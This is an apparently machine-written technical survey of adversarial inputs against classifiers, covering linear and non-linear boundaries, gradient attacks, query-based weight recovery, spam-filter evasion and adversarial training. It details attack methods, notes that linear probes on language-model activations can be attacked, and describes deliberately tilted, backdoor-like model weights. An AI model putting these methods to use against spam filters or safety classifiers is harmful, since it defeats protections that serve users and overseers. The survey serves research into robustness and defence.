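# Non-linear learning algorithms and decision boundaries as a defence against adversarial inputs

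## What is an adversarial input, and how could a different boundary stop it?

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly, in a way chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, after a learning algorithm has fitted it to labelled examples. The change usually doesn't affect the input's meaning, so a person still reads the same advertisement or sees the same animal in the photograph.

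*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the earliest adversarial inputs to spam filtering in 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word and compares the total with a threshold. Ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks mislabel photographs after barely visible changes. Between these findings, the idea spread that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool because the boundary between their classes can bend. Biggio and Roli consider this wrong as a general claim. Non-linearity by itself is no protection, but some non-linear boundaries may still be robust.

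### Boundaries, distances and budgets

A classifier with two classes typically computes a score f(x) for an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), a list of numbers such as the brightnesses of an image's pixels. It answers with one class where the score is positive and the other where it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes, f(x) = 0. To change the label, an attacker has to move x at least the distance r(x) to the boundary, which is the size of the smallest perturbation δ for which x + δ gets a different label. A short formula gives this distance for a flat boundary, but there is usually no such formula for a curved one, which causes much of the trouble described below.

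The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 is a perturbation of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. Biggio and Roli note that ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on images spread a faint blur over all the pixels, while an ℓ1 attack changes a few pixels strongly and looks like grains of salt and pepper.

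The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in the stated norm. Clean error is the proportion of unaltered inputs that the classifier mislabels. Robust error also counts inputs that the classifier would mislabel after some perturbation within the budget, so it can never be lower than clean error, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

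Some studies instead report the adversarial robustness ρ, the average of r(x) over the inputs. This average can hide inputs that lie close to the boundary. If half the inputs lie 0.1 from the boundary and half lie 1.9 from it, ρ is 1, but an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can still cause half of them to be misclassified. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against an increasing attack budget. The curves of two classifiers can cross, so the classifier with fewer errors on clean inputs can be the less accurate one once the budget is large enough.

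### The learning algorithms

Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both label an input by the sign of a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x + b, so their decision boundary is a plane. Logistic regression is trained to fit the probabilities of the classes, while a linear SVM is trained to find the plane with the widest margin between them, usually with some allowance for points on the wrong side.

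A kernel SVM scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to training examples, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b, where the kernel k measures similarity. Its boundary is flat in a space of derived features but can be curved in the original input space. A popular kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), exp(−γ‖x − c‖²), which equals 1 at a centre c and falls towards zero with distance, faster for larger γ. An RBF network uses these functions as its neurons.

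A decision tree is a series of if-else tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. The tests divide the input space into boxes, and each box gets a label. The nearest-neighbour rule stores the training set without fitting a model to it, and gives a new input the label of the closest stored example, or the most common label among the k closest. A deep network passes the input through many layers, each of which typically forms weighted sums and then applies a simple non-linear function to them. Together, the layers can produce very complex boundaries.

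### The proposal, in two versions

The proposal is to choose a learning algorithm whose decision boundary follows the classes closely, so that no correctly labelled input lies near a region with the wrong label. This covers two aims, which correspond to the two effects Biggio and Roli find in their survey of how defences reshape decision boundaries. The first is to fit the border between the classes better, leaving a margin shaped to the perturbations the attacker can make. The second is to enclose each class tightly and leave anything outside unlabelled. Enclosure deals with what they call blind spots, regions with hardly any training data, which the algorithm can assign to either class with almost no increase in training loss.

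A two-dimensional example shows the difference between the two. Let one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and let the other be a thin ring at radius 3. No straight line separates these classes. If the whole ring were on one side of a line, the centre of the disc would be on that side too, because it is the midpoint of the ring points (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and a half-plane that contains two points also contains their midpoint. A line that just touches the disc can label the whole disc correctly, but it then mislabels about 61 per cent of the ring.

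A circular boundary of radius 2, with the score f(x) = ‖x‖ − 2, has zero clean error. Each disc point is at least 1 from the boundary in ℓ2 distance and each ring point is exactly 1 away, so robust error is also zero for every ℓ2 budget below 1. No boundary of any shape can do better, because the classes are only 2 apart. At larger budgets, an attacker can move a disc point and a ring point to the same place, where no boundary could label both correctly.

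A curved boundary is not enough on its own. A circle of radius 1.1 or 2.9 also separates the classes perfectly, but leaves some points only 0.1 from the boundary. Its clean error is the same as that of the better circle, which has radius 2. The choice of norm matters here too. If changes are measured in ℓ∞, an attacker can move a disc point diagonally, changing both coordinates at once, and reach the circle of radius 2 with a budget of about 0.71.

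In the enclosing version, suppose the classifier accepts radii up to 1.2 as disc and radii from 2.8 to 3.2 as ring, and rejects everything else. To pass a disc point off as a ring point, the attacker must now move it by at least 1.8, up from 1. The classifier also rejects an input at radius 10, which the single circle labels as ring although it resembles nothing in the training data. However, it also rejects genuine disc inputs with a little measurement noise, such as one at radius 1.3. An attacker who only wants to block legitimate inputs has to move them by just over 0.2. Biggio and Roli describe this trade-off between security and errors on clean inputs as a general consequence of tighter enclosure.

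The same limit applies to both versions. No learning algorithm can separate an altered input from genuine members of the other class if their features have become indistinguishable. The fault is then in the features, and changing the boundary cannot fix it.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the trained parameters. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but it is made to test the classifier against the worst case, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters.

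Lack of access to a model doesn't necessarily stop an attacker, because adversarial inputs transfer. An input built to fool one model often fools another model for the same task, even one from a different learning algorithm. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to build adversarial inputs, and send those inputs to the real target.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used a substitute model to attack models they had trained on Amazon's and Google's commercial services with a standard set of handwritten digits. They started with 100 digit images, had the service label them, and trained the substitute on those labels. They then repeatedly generated synthetic images, had the service label them, and retrained the substitute. After 800 queries, inputs built on a logistic regression substitute fooled the Amazon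 model 96.19 per cent of the time and the Google model 88.94 per cent. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the changes were visible. Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, according to its documentation, which made it easy for the substitute to match. Google had not disclosed its method, so the attack there worked without knowledge of the learning algorithm.

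This weakens the case for non-linear boundaries as a defence. A complicated boundary may be hard for an attacker to compute with directly, but the attacker can often design the attack on a smoother approximation of it.

### How to measure robustness

r(x) can rarely be computed exactly for a curved boundary, so researchers bound it from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If a perturbation of size 1.3 changes the label, the boundary is at most 1.3 away. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the input's label, so it gives a lower bound.

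The point (1, 0) in the disc illustrates both. Moving it to (2.3, 0) changes its label to ring, so r ≤ 1.3. A perturbation of length t changes ‖x‖, and therefore the score, by at most t. The score at (1, 0) is −1, so no perturbation shorter than 1 can bring it to zero. This argument is a certificate for every budget below 1. The true distance lies between 1 and 1.3, and a more careful attack would lower the upper bound to 1.

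A failed attack gives no bound on the distance to the boundary. Suppose the attacker had searched only to the left of (1, 0), with a budget of 2.5. The search would have ended at (−1.5, 0), still inside the circle, and found nothing, even though the boundary was 1 away to the right. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) state in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful method is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

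Attacks and certificates bracket error rates in the same way. Attack results give a lower bound on robust error. The share of test inputs without a certificate of a correct label gives an upper bound on the error that any attack could cause. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) uses its certificates this way. If an attack leaves 30 of 100 inputs with wrong labels and certificates cover 45, the robust error is between 30 and 55 per cent. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the share of inputs that are neither successfully attacked nor certified the certification gap. Zhao remarks that certificates tend to be conservative, so a missing certificate is not evidence of weakness.

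### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Failed attacks are especially misleading with non-linear classifiers because most strong attacks rely on the gradient of the score at x, the direction in which the score rises fastest. A white-box attacker computes this gradient, takes a small step along or against it, whichever leads towards the boundary, and repeats until the label flips.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to the attacker although adversarial inputs still exist nearby. It is easy to cause by accident. If the circle classifier outputs only −1 or +1 instead of ‖x‖ − 2, the boundary stays where it was and (1, 0) is still 1 away from it, but the score is now constant on each side. Its gradient there is zero, which gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. Smooth functions can have nearly the same effect. An RBF unit with γ = 1 has a slope of about 10⁻¹⁰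 at distance 5 from its centre, which may be too small for an attack to use. A decision tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient is zero there too. Many of the classifiers that look most promising as non-linear defences are therefore also the ones on which a standard attack is most likely to fail because of masked gradients, even when adversarial inputs exist nearby.

Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should raise suspicion about a defence. Random search may find adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none, black-box attacks may do better than white-box ones, or one large step may work better than many small ones. The attack's success rate may also stop rising as the allowed change to the input grows, or stay below 100 per cent when the change is unlimited. That last result cannot be right, because an attacker without limits could replace the input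 with a member of another class. Athalye and colleagues add that checking for these symptoms may not catch every case.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence under test. Against the −1/+1 classifier, an attacker would only need to keep the stepped answers but take the gradient from a smooth approximation such as ‖x‖ − 2. Athalye and colleagues used this technique, among others, to defeat most of the defences they examined. NIST now asks that any new defence be evaluated with strong adaptive attacks. Practice still lags behind this standard. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed attack tests can invalidate robustness claims based on them, and *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) blames non-rigorous evaluation for slow progress even on small perturbations, which it treats as a toy problem.

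### Adversarial training

The main rival to changing the learning algorithm is to change what it trains on. Adversarial training fits the model to inputs perturbed to do the most harm to its current state. Ordinary training picks parameters θ that make the average loss small, the loss being a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

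where y is the correct label. The inner maximum is an attack, and in practice researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent: step in the direction that raises the loss, pull the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeat. The outer minimum then adjusts the model to label the attacked inputs correctly.

On the disc and ring, ordinary training might settle on a circle of radius 1.2, which makes no clean errors. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would move disc points out to radius 1.5 and ring points in to 2.5, and only circles between those radii would label them all correctly. The same procedure would leave a linear classifier far from zero error, because it can only select among boundaries that the learning algorithm can draw, and no straight line separates the disc from the ring. NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences that have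 held up against stronger attacks. It usually raises clean error, and it takes a lot of computation because each round of training has to generate new attacks.

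## Why are linear classifiers especially exposed?

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its input features, so changing a feature by a given amount always has the same effect on the score. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate the most damaging change exactly and reuse it on other inputs. Whether that change is small enough to go unnoticed depends on the weights and the data. Researchers disagree about how much of the vulnerability to adversarial inputs linearity explains.

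### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose an input x has n features and its score is f(x) = w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, which is the sum of the changes to the features, each multiplied by its weight. To reach the boundary, the attacker needs a δ for which w·δ = −f(x). The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. Doubling the perturbation doubles its effect, so the distance to the boundary is

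r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w. For ℓ∞ it is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, because the attacker can change every feature by the full budget. For ℓ1 it is the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best to use the whole budget on that one feature.

A linear classifier with w = (3, −4) and b = 0 gives the input x = (3, 1) a score of 5. The ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is 5/5 = 1, and the nearest boundary point is (2.4, 1.8). The ℓ∞ distance is 5/7, or about 0.71, and the attacker reaches the boundary by lowering the first feature and raising the second by that amount. The ℓ1 distance is 5/4 = 1.25, and the attacker reaches the boundary by raising only the second feature.

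With more than two classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between classes j and k is again flat, with weights w_j − w_k. r(x) is the distance from x to the nearest boundary between its predicted class and any other.

This formula gives the attacker the smallest perturbation that works. The upper and lower bounds on its size therefore coincide, whereas researchers have to find them separately for a curved boundary. Robust error is the share of test inputs that are already misclassified or lie within ε of the boundary, so it is easy to measure accurately.

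### Many small changes add up

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the perturbation that raises the score most is δ = ε·sign(w), which moves each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The opposite perturbation lowers the score most. In both cases the score moves by

ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where m is the mean absolute weight. (This assumes that every feature can move both ways. A pixel that is already black can't get darker, so the attacker may achieve a little less in practice.) Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their account of adversarial inputs on this sum. The budget applies to each feature separately and stays the same however many features there are, while the change in score can grow in proportion to n.

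A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 150,528. Let m be 0.01 and ε be 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on the scale Goodfellow and colleagues used for photographs. The score then moves by about 10.5. In logistic regression, that can move an input's score from −5 to 5.5, which raises the estimated probability of the positive class from 0.7 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

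Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because when the sign of each change is random, most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal magnitude, the typical movement is εm√n, or about 0.027, which is 388 times smaller than the movement an attacker can cause. A classifier can therefore cope well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger than the noise. A theorem covered two sections later extends this comparison to curved boundaries.

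### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the calculation into an attack on any model with a usable gradient. The fast gradient sign method computes how the training loss J changes with each input feature, keeps only the signs, and takes one step of size ε:

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓJ).

This is exact for logistic regression, but only an approximation for most models, because their gradient can change direction during the step. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). Its gradient with respect to x is −y·σ(−y·f(x))·w, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Since σ is always positive, it doesn't affect the signs, and the step is −yε·sign(w) at every input. This is the worst perturbation from the previous calculation. It lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖₁, and since the loss depends only on y·f(x), no other perturbation within the budget can raise the loss further.

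The method was tested on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25. The error of a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. A softmax classifier, the version of logistic regression for more than two classes, reached 99.9 per cent error with an average confidence of 79.3 per cent. The method is only approximate for a softmax classifier, since the gradient mixes the weight vectors of several classes, but a better attack could have raised the error by only about 0.1 percentage points.

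A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The errors are therefore real, but they do not show that a linear classifier fails on changes nobody can see, which became important in the dispute that followed.

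### One direction serves every input

The gradient of a linear score is w at every point. An attacker can therefore compute ε·sign(w) once, subtract it from every input of the positive class and add it to every input of the negative class. With the circular boundary around the disc, the attacker needs a new direction for each input, because the shortest way out is to the right from (1, 0) but upwards from (0, 1).

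For a spam filter, the fixed direction amounts to a list of words. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studies naive Bayes, a filter that learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email. A message's score is a constant plus the sum, over its features, of log [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)], so the filter is linear. Words typical of legitimate email lower the score, and if all words are equally easy to add, the spammer does best by adding the ones that lower it most.

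The test used messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. Before the attack, the filter missed 94 spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words in each message with synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounted for the attack. For each incoming message, it considered which spam messages the attacker might have disguised to look like that one, and it missed only 93 spam messages under the word-adding attack. But the test favoured the filter, which was given the attacker's cost function and faced an attack still aimed at the plain filter. When both sides adapted over repeated rounds, the new filter kept outperforming plain naive Bayes, but the two sides never reached a stable point. Words that spammers had overused stopped looking legitimate,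 so spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful to spammers again.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that early work on spam let an attacker change even the whole text, whereas work on images usually looks for the smallest possible change. The spam results show how easily an attacker can find an effective direction, but give little evidence of whether a reader would notice the change.

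### Recovering the weights by queries

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped this assumption and let the attacker send test inputs and see only the labels. If the features are continuous, this is enough to recover the weights to any precision:

1. The attacker starts with one blocked input and one accepted input, and changes the features of the blocked one, one at a time, to match the accepted one. The label flips at some point, and the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so the attacker can call the size of this weight 1.
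2. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval on that feature to find a point almost exactly on the boundary, then moves the feature by one unit. The score is now about 1 away from the threshold.
3. For each other feature, the attacker finds how far it has to move to flip the label back. A feature that has to move by 4 units has a weight of about 1/4.

The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers. If the size of an attack is a weighted sum of the changes to the features, the smallest attack that gets past the classifier changes a single feature, the one with the largest classifier weight relative to its weight in that sum. This is the weighted ℓ1 case of the distance formula.

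Word features are harder to attack because a word is either in a message or not, so the attacker can't adjust it gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a spammer doesn't need to know every weight. Their algorithm starts from a message the filter accepts and edits it towards the intended spam. Each edit removes one difference between the two messages or replaces two differences with one, and is kept only if the filter still accepts the result. When no such edit is left, the message differs from the intended spam by at most twice as many words as the minimum needed to pass the filter.

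They tested the attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median attack changed 23 words to pass the naive Bayes filter and 10 to pass the maximum entropy filter. More than half of the attacks came within 17 per cent of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50 per cent. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, which an email provider might well notice, but lists of 1,000 words cut the median to between 9,000 and 25,000. These figures exclude the 16.3 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 27.6 per cent of maximum entropy runs in which the attack found no usable starting pair.

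A spammer can reuse the words found through one set of queries in many messages. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that adding 30 words chosen through queries got half of the blocked spam past either of the two filters they tested. Without any queries, a spammer could get the same result by adding 150 or fewer words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam.

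Their comparison of the two filters also shows that a more accurate filter can be more exposed. With both filters set to block 10 per cent of legitimate email, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes, but it relied more heavily on a few features. Its strongest indicator of legitimate email could move the median blocked message 63 per cent of the way to the threshold, compared with 13 per cent for naive Bayes.

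Efficient query attacks also work against some non-linear classifiers. Nelson and colleagues later extended them to classifiers in which one class fills a convex region, such as the disc.

### Tanay and Griffin's objection

The score moves by εmn, but the label changes only if that movement exceeds the score's distance from zero. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the linear explanation leaves out this distance. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as an image gets larger, w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of εmn to w·x stays constant and the extra dimensions give the attacker no advantage.

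One experiment tested the effect of image size by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51, and adding a little noise to both versions. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7 per cent at each size. Making it mislabel 99 per cent of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, and the altered digits looked equally distorted.

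They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial inputs at all. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, a linear SVM gave the left half weights near 0 and the right half weights near 1. The distance formula shows why the attack fails. With 5,000 weights of 1 and a threshold halfway between the classes, a black image has a score of −2,500, and a budget of 0.007 per pixel moves that score by only 35. To reach the boundary, the attacker must change every pixel on the right by 0.5, which turns that half grey, midway between the two classes.

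The task is artificial, as they admit, and it refutes only the claim that every linear classifier on high-dimensional inputs is vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues had made the weaker claim that a linear model can have adversarial inputs if it has enough features. But the example shows that εmn alone isn't enough to predict which linear classifiers are vulnerable, or how vulnerable they are.

Researchers also disagree about how the altered digits look. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the perturbation had no recognisable connection with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin think it roughly resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, so the attack partly moves a digit towards the other class. In their view, the MNIST results do little to explain the faint, noise-like changes that fool deep networks on photographs, which look quite different.

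### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin propose that the vulnerability comes from the angle of the boundary. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and they hardly vary in some directions. A boundary can tilt in such a direction and come very close to the data without changing the label of any real image.

Suppose a dataset has two features, with x₁ = −1 in one class, x₁ = 1 in the other, and x₂ = 0 in both. The score f(x) = x₁ puts every input at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the boundary. The score f(x) = x₁ + 10x₂ gives every real input the same label, because x₂ is always 0, but reduces the distance to 1/√101, or about 0.1. An attacker can now cross the boundary by making a small change to x₂, which never varied in the training data.

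Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by comparing a classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which labels each input by the closer of the two class averages. The nearest-centroid boundary is the plane halfway between the averages and at right angles to the line joining them. If another plane passes through the same midpoint but its weight vector makes an angle θ with that line, its distance from each average is cos θ times the nearest-centroid distance.

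A learning algorithm can produce such a tilt by fitting chance patterns in the training data. In the black-and-white task, 5 per cent of the images were replaced with pure noise, so no classifier could do better than 2.5 per cent error on new data. An SVM that was allowed some training errors tilted by about 3 degrees, while one that had to fit every training example tilted by about 87 degrees. Barely visible, noise-like changes were enough to fool the second SVM. These changes resembled the perturbations that fool deep networks, although the classifier was linear.

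On the MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty on large weights, which the next section covers as a defence, raised the tilt from about 4 degrees to about 83. At 83 degrees, a boundary through the midpoint between the class averages would be only about an eighth as far from them as the nearest-centroid boundary. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so some tilt improved accuracy and the rest was overfitting. However, low test error doesn't guarantee a small tilt. Rescaling each pixel before training, according to how much it varied, reduced test error to 1.2 per cent but raised the tilt to about 86 degrees. An attacker could then change the label by altering pixels that weren't part of the digit.

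Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, later tilted a boundary deliberately. They trained a logistic regression model on the 3s and 7s and looked for a direction u in which the images don't vary, so that u·x = 0 for every natural image. On MNIST, the outer pixels that no digit ever reaches provide one. They then replaced the weights w with

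w′ = w + ku.

For natural images, w′·x = w·x, so every score stays the same. But the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is now |w·x + b| / ‖w′‖, which falls towards zero as k grows. Across five models with k between 0 and 100, test error stayed at 2.0 per cent while the perturbation needed to turn a 3 into a 7 shrank steadily.

A similar change to the first layer of a neural network trained on photographs of house numbers left its accuracy at 92.0 per cent but cut the median perturbation from 1.5 to 0.067. Tanay and colleagues warn that a dishonest supplier could sell a model that passes every accuracy test but contains a deliberate weakness of this kind.

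### What survives of the linear account

A linear classifier with many features is not necessarily vulnerable, because its score can grow along with the number of features. This objection does not affect the distance formula or the attack that follows from it, which are undisputed mathematics. It also does not affect the comparison with random noise, which concerns two perturbations of the same input to the same classifier.

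The enlarged digits test only one way of adding features, though. Interpolated pixels repeat the information in their neighbours, so they add as much to the score as to the attacker's power to change it. Irrelevant features add to the attacker's power without helping to separate the classes. Suppose one feature with a weight of 1 separates the classes, with values of −1 and 1. Suppose also that there are 10,000 irrelevant features, which vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that training gives each a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. Together they usually shift the score by only about 0.1, so clean error hardly changes. But they raise ‖w‖₁ from 1 to 11, which reduces the typical ℓ∞ distance to the boundary from 1 to about 0.09.

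In ℓ2, the typical distance in this example falls only from 1 to 0.995, and the boundary tilts by less than 6 degrees. A classifier can therefore be safe by one measure and exposed by the other, which partly explains why the two accounts disagree. Goodfellow and colleagues worked in ℓ∞, where thousands of tiny weights matter a great deal, while Tanay and Griffin worked in ℓ2, where they may hardly matter.

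Linear classifiers are also exposed for reasons that don't depend on this dispute. Their boundary is always a plane, and for some data, such as the disc and the ring, no plane leaves a wide margin between the classes. Whatever the margin, an attacker can find the best perturbation without a search and reuse its direction on every input. A later section covers the separate claim that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

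### Linear layers in current systems

Many current systems still end in a linear classifier. Developers also train linear classifiers on the internal activations of large language models, for example to detect harmful requests. The robustness of these classifiers likewise depends on how far the activations lie from a flat boundary.

Concept bottleneck models are an example from image recognition. The first part of such a model scores an image for concepts that people can understand, such as whether a bird has a curved beak, and a linear layer then turns these scores into a class. The design makes decisions easier to explain, but it also gives an attacker a short list of meaningful features with known weights. In a preprint, Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, derives the smallest change to the concept scores that lifts a target class t above the current class y.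 Apart from a tiny extra push to cross the boundary, it is

δ = β(w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²,

where β is the lead of y over t. The length of this change is β/‖w_t − w_y‖, which is the ℓ2 distance formula for the boundary between two classes. When other classes might overtake the target, a slightly longer calculation takes all the boundaries into account.

Sridhar tested a model with 312 concepts on 15 species of bird. The average perturbation had a norm of 0.46, and the model's accuracy was 72.2 per cent. Adding a reward for larger distances during training raised the norm to 14.3 and lowered accuracy to 70.2 per cent. The two figures in the abstract, a norm of over 4,200 and an accuracy loss of 2.2 points, come from different models. The model with a norm of about 4,250 had an accuracy of 61.6 per cent.

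The larger norm is also hard to interpret as a distance. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so no two lists of 312 scores can be more than about 17.7 apart. If an input were 4,250 from the nearest boundary, every possible list of scores would get the same label, and the model couldn't classify 15 species with 61.6 per cent accuracy. The undefended result is more believable, but it measures changes made directly to the concept scores. An attacker who controls only the image still has to find pixels that produce those scores, and the first part of the model, which computes them, is not linear.

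## Can a linear classifier be hardened without changing its form?

A linear classifier can be hardened to a degree without changing its form. Under the distance formula, training can move the boundary away from the data by finding weights that have a small dual norm and still give high scores. The hardened classifier runs about as fast as any other linear one, so a non-linear defence has to beat it, not just an ordinary linear classifier, to justify the extra computation.

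### Adversarial training for logistic regression

Adversarial training needs no search for attacks in logistic regression, because the worst ℓ∞ attack always lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖₁. Substituting this into the ordinary loss gives

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Minimising the average of this loss is adversarial training with the inner maximisation solved exactly. The loss is also convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

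Goodfellow and colleagues derived this loss but misplaced y in the exponent, printing it as y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b). This is correct for y = 1, but for y = −1 it reverses the sign of ε‖w‖₁, as if the attack helped the classifier. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the correct form for a model without b.

The adversarial loss resembles ordinary logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) + λ‖w‖₁, but has the norm inside the logarithm. An ordinary penalty discourages large weights equally strongly throughout training. In the adversarial loss, a small increase in ‖w‖₁ raises the loss at a rate of ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label after the attack. That probability is 0.7 per cent if the attacked input still has a score of 5 on the correct side, so the rate is close to zero, and 99.3 per cent if the score is 5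 on the wrong side, so the rate is close to ε. Because the rate never exceeds ε, an ordinary ℓ1 penalty with λ = ε always gives a loss at least as large as the adversarial one.

The pressure fades only if the model can learn to label the attacked inputs correctly. Otherwise, adversarial training worsens underfitting. Suppose 100 independent features each take the value 1 or −1, and each matches the label 60 per cent of the time. Ordinary logistic regression gives them equal weights and labels about 98 per cent of clean inputs correctly. But if an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.25, each unit of weight raises the average score for the correct label by only 0.2 and lets the attacker lower it by 0.25. Adversarial training then sets every weight to zero, and the classifier can only guess.

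The ordinary classifier does no better under this attack, getting less than a third of the inputs right. A classifier that used only one feature would still get 60 per cent right, because an attacker can't turn a 1 into a −1 with a budget of 0.25. Minimising the adversarial loss doesn't lead to this solution, because a unit of weight on that feature raises the margin by 0.75 where the feature is right and lowers it by 1.25 where it is wrong. Since the feature is wrong for 40 per cent of inputs, the average margin falls.

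Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with an ℓ1 weight penalty on a maxout neural network trained on handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5 per cent error on its training data, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit. The penalty overestimates the attacker's power even more in a deep network than in logistic regression, so the difference between these two coefficients does not show how large the difference would be for a linear model.

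### Recent results on training

Feng and Paudice studied adversarial training by gradient descent when a plane can separate the classes even after the attack. They prove that, with any constant step size, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin on the attacked data, which can differ from the direction that ordinary training finds. In one of their examples, the inputs (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) both belong to the positive class, b is zero and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.25. Ordinary training approaches the direction (2, 1). An attacker can reduce the second feature of the first input to zero, so adversarial training approaches (1, 0), which ignores that feature.

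It approaches very slowly, with the remaining distance after t steps shrinking roughly in proportion to ln ln t / ln t. That ratio is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.15 after a billion. Feng and Paudice also show that, for any budget and any number of steps, some dataset keeps the loss above its minimum by at least a fixed amount. The loss may also keep rising from time to time however long training continues, whereas in ordinary logistic regression on separable data it eventually decreases steadily. A convex loss therefore doesn't make adversarial training easy in practice.

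For regression, where the model predicts a number y, an ℓ2 attack turns the squared error into

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₂)² = (y − w·x)² + 2ε‖w‖₂|y − w·x| + ε²‖w‖₂².

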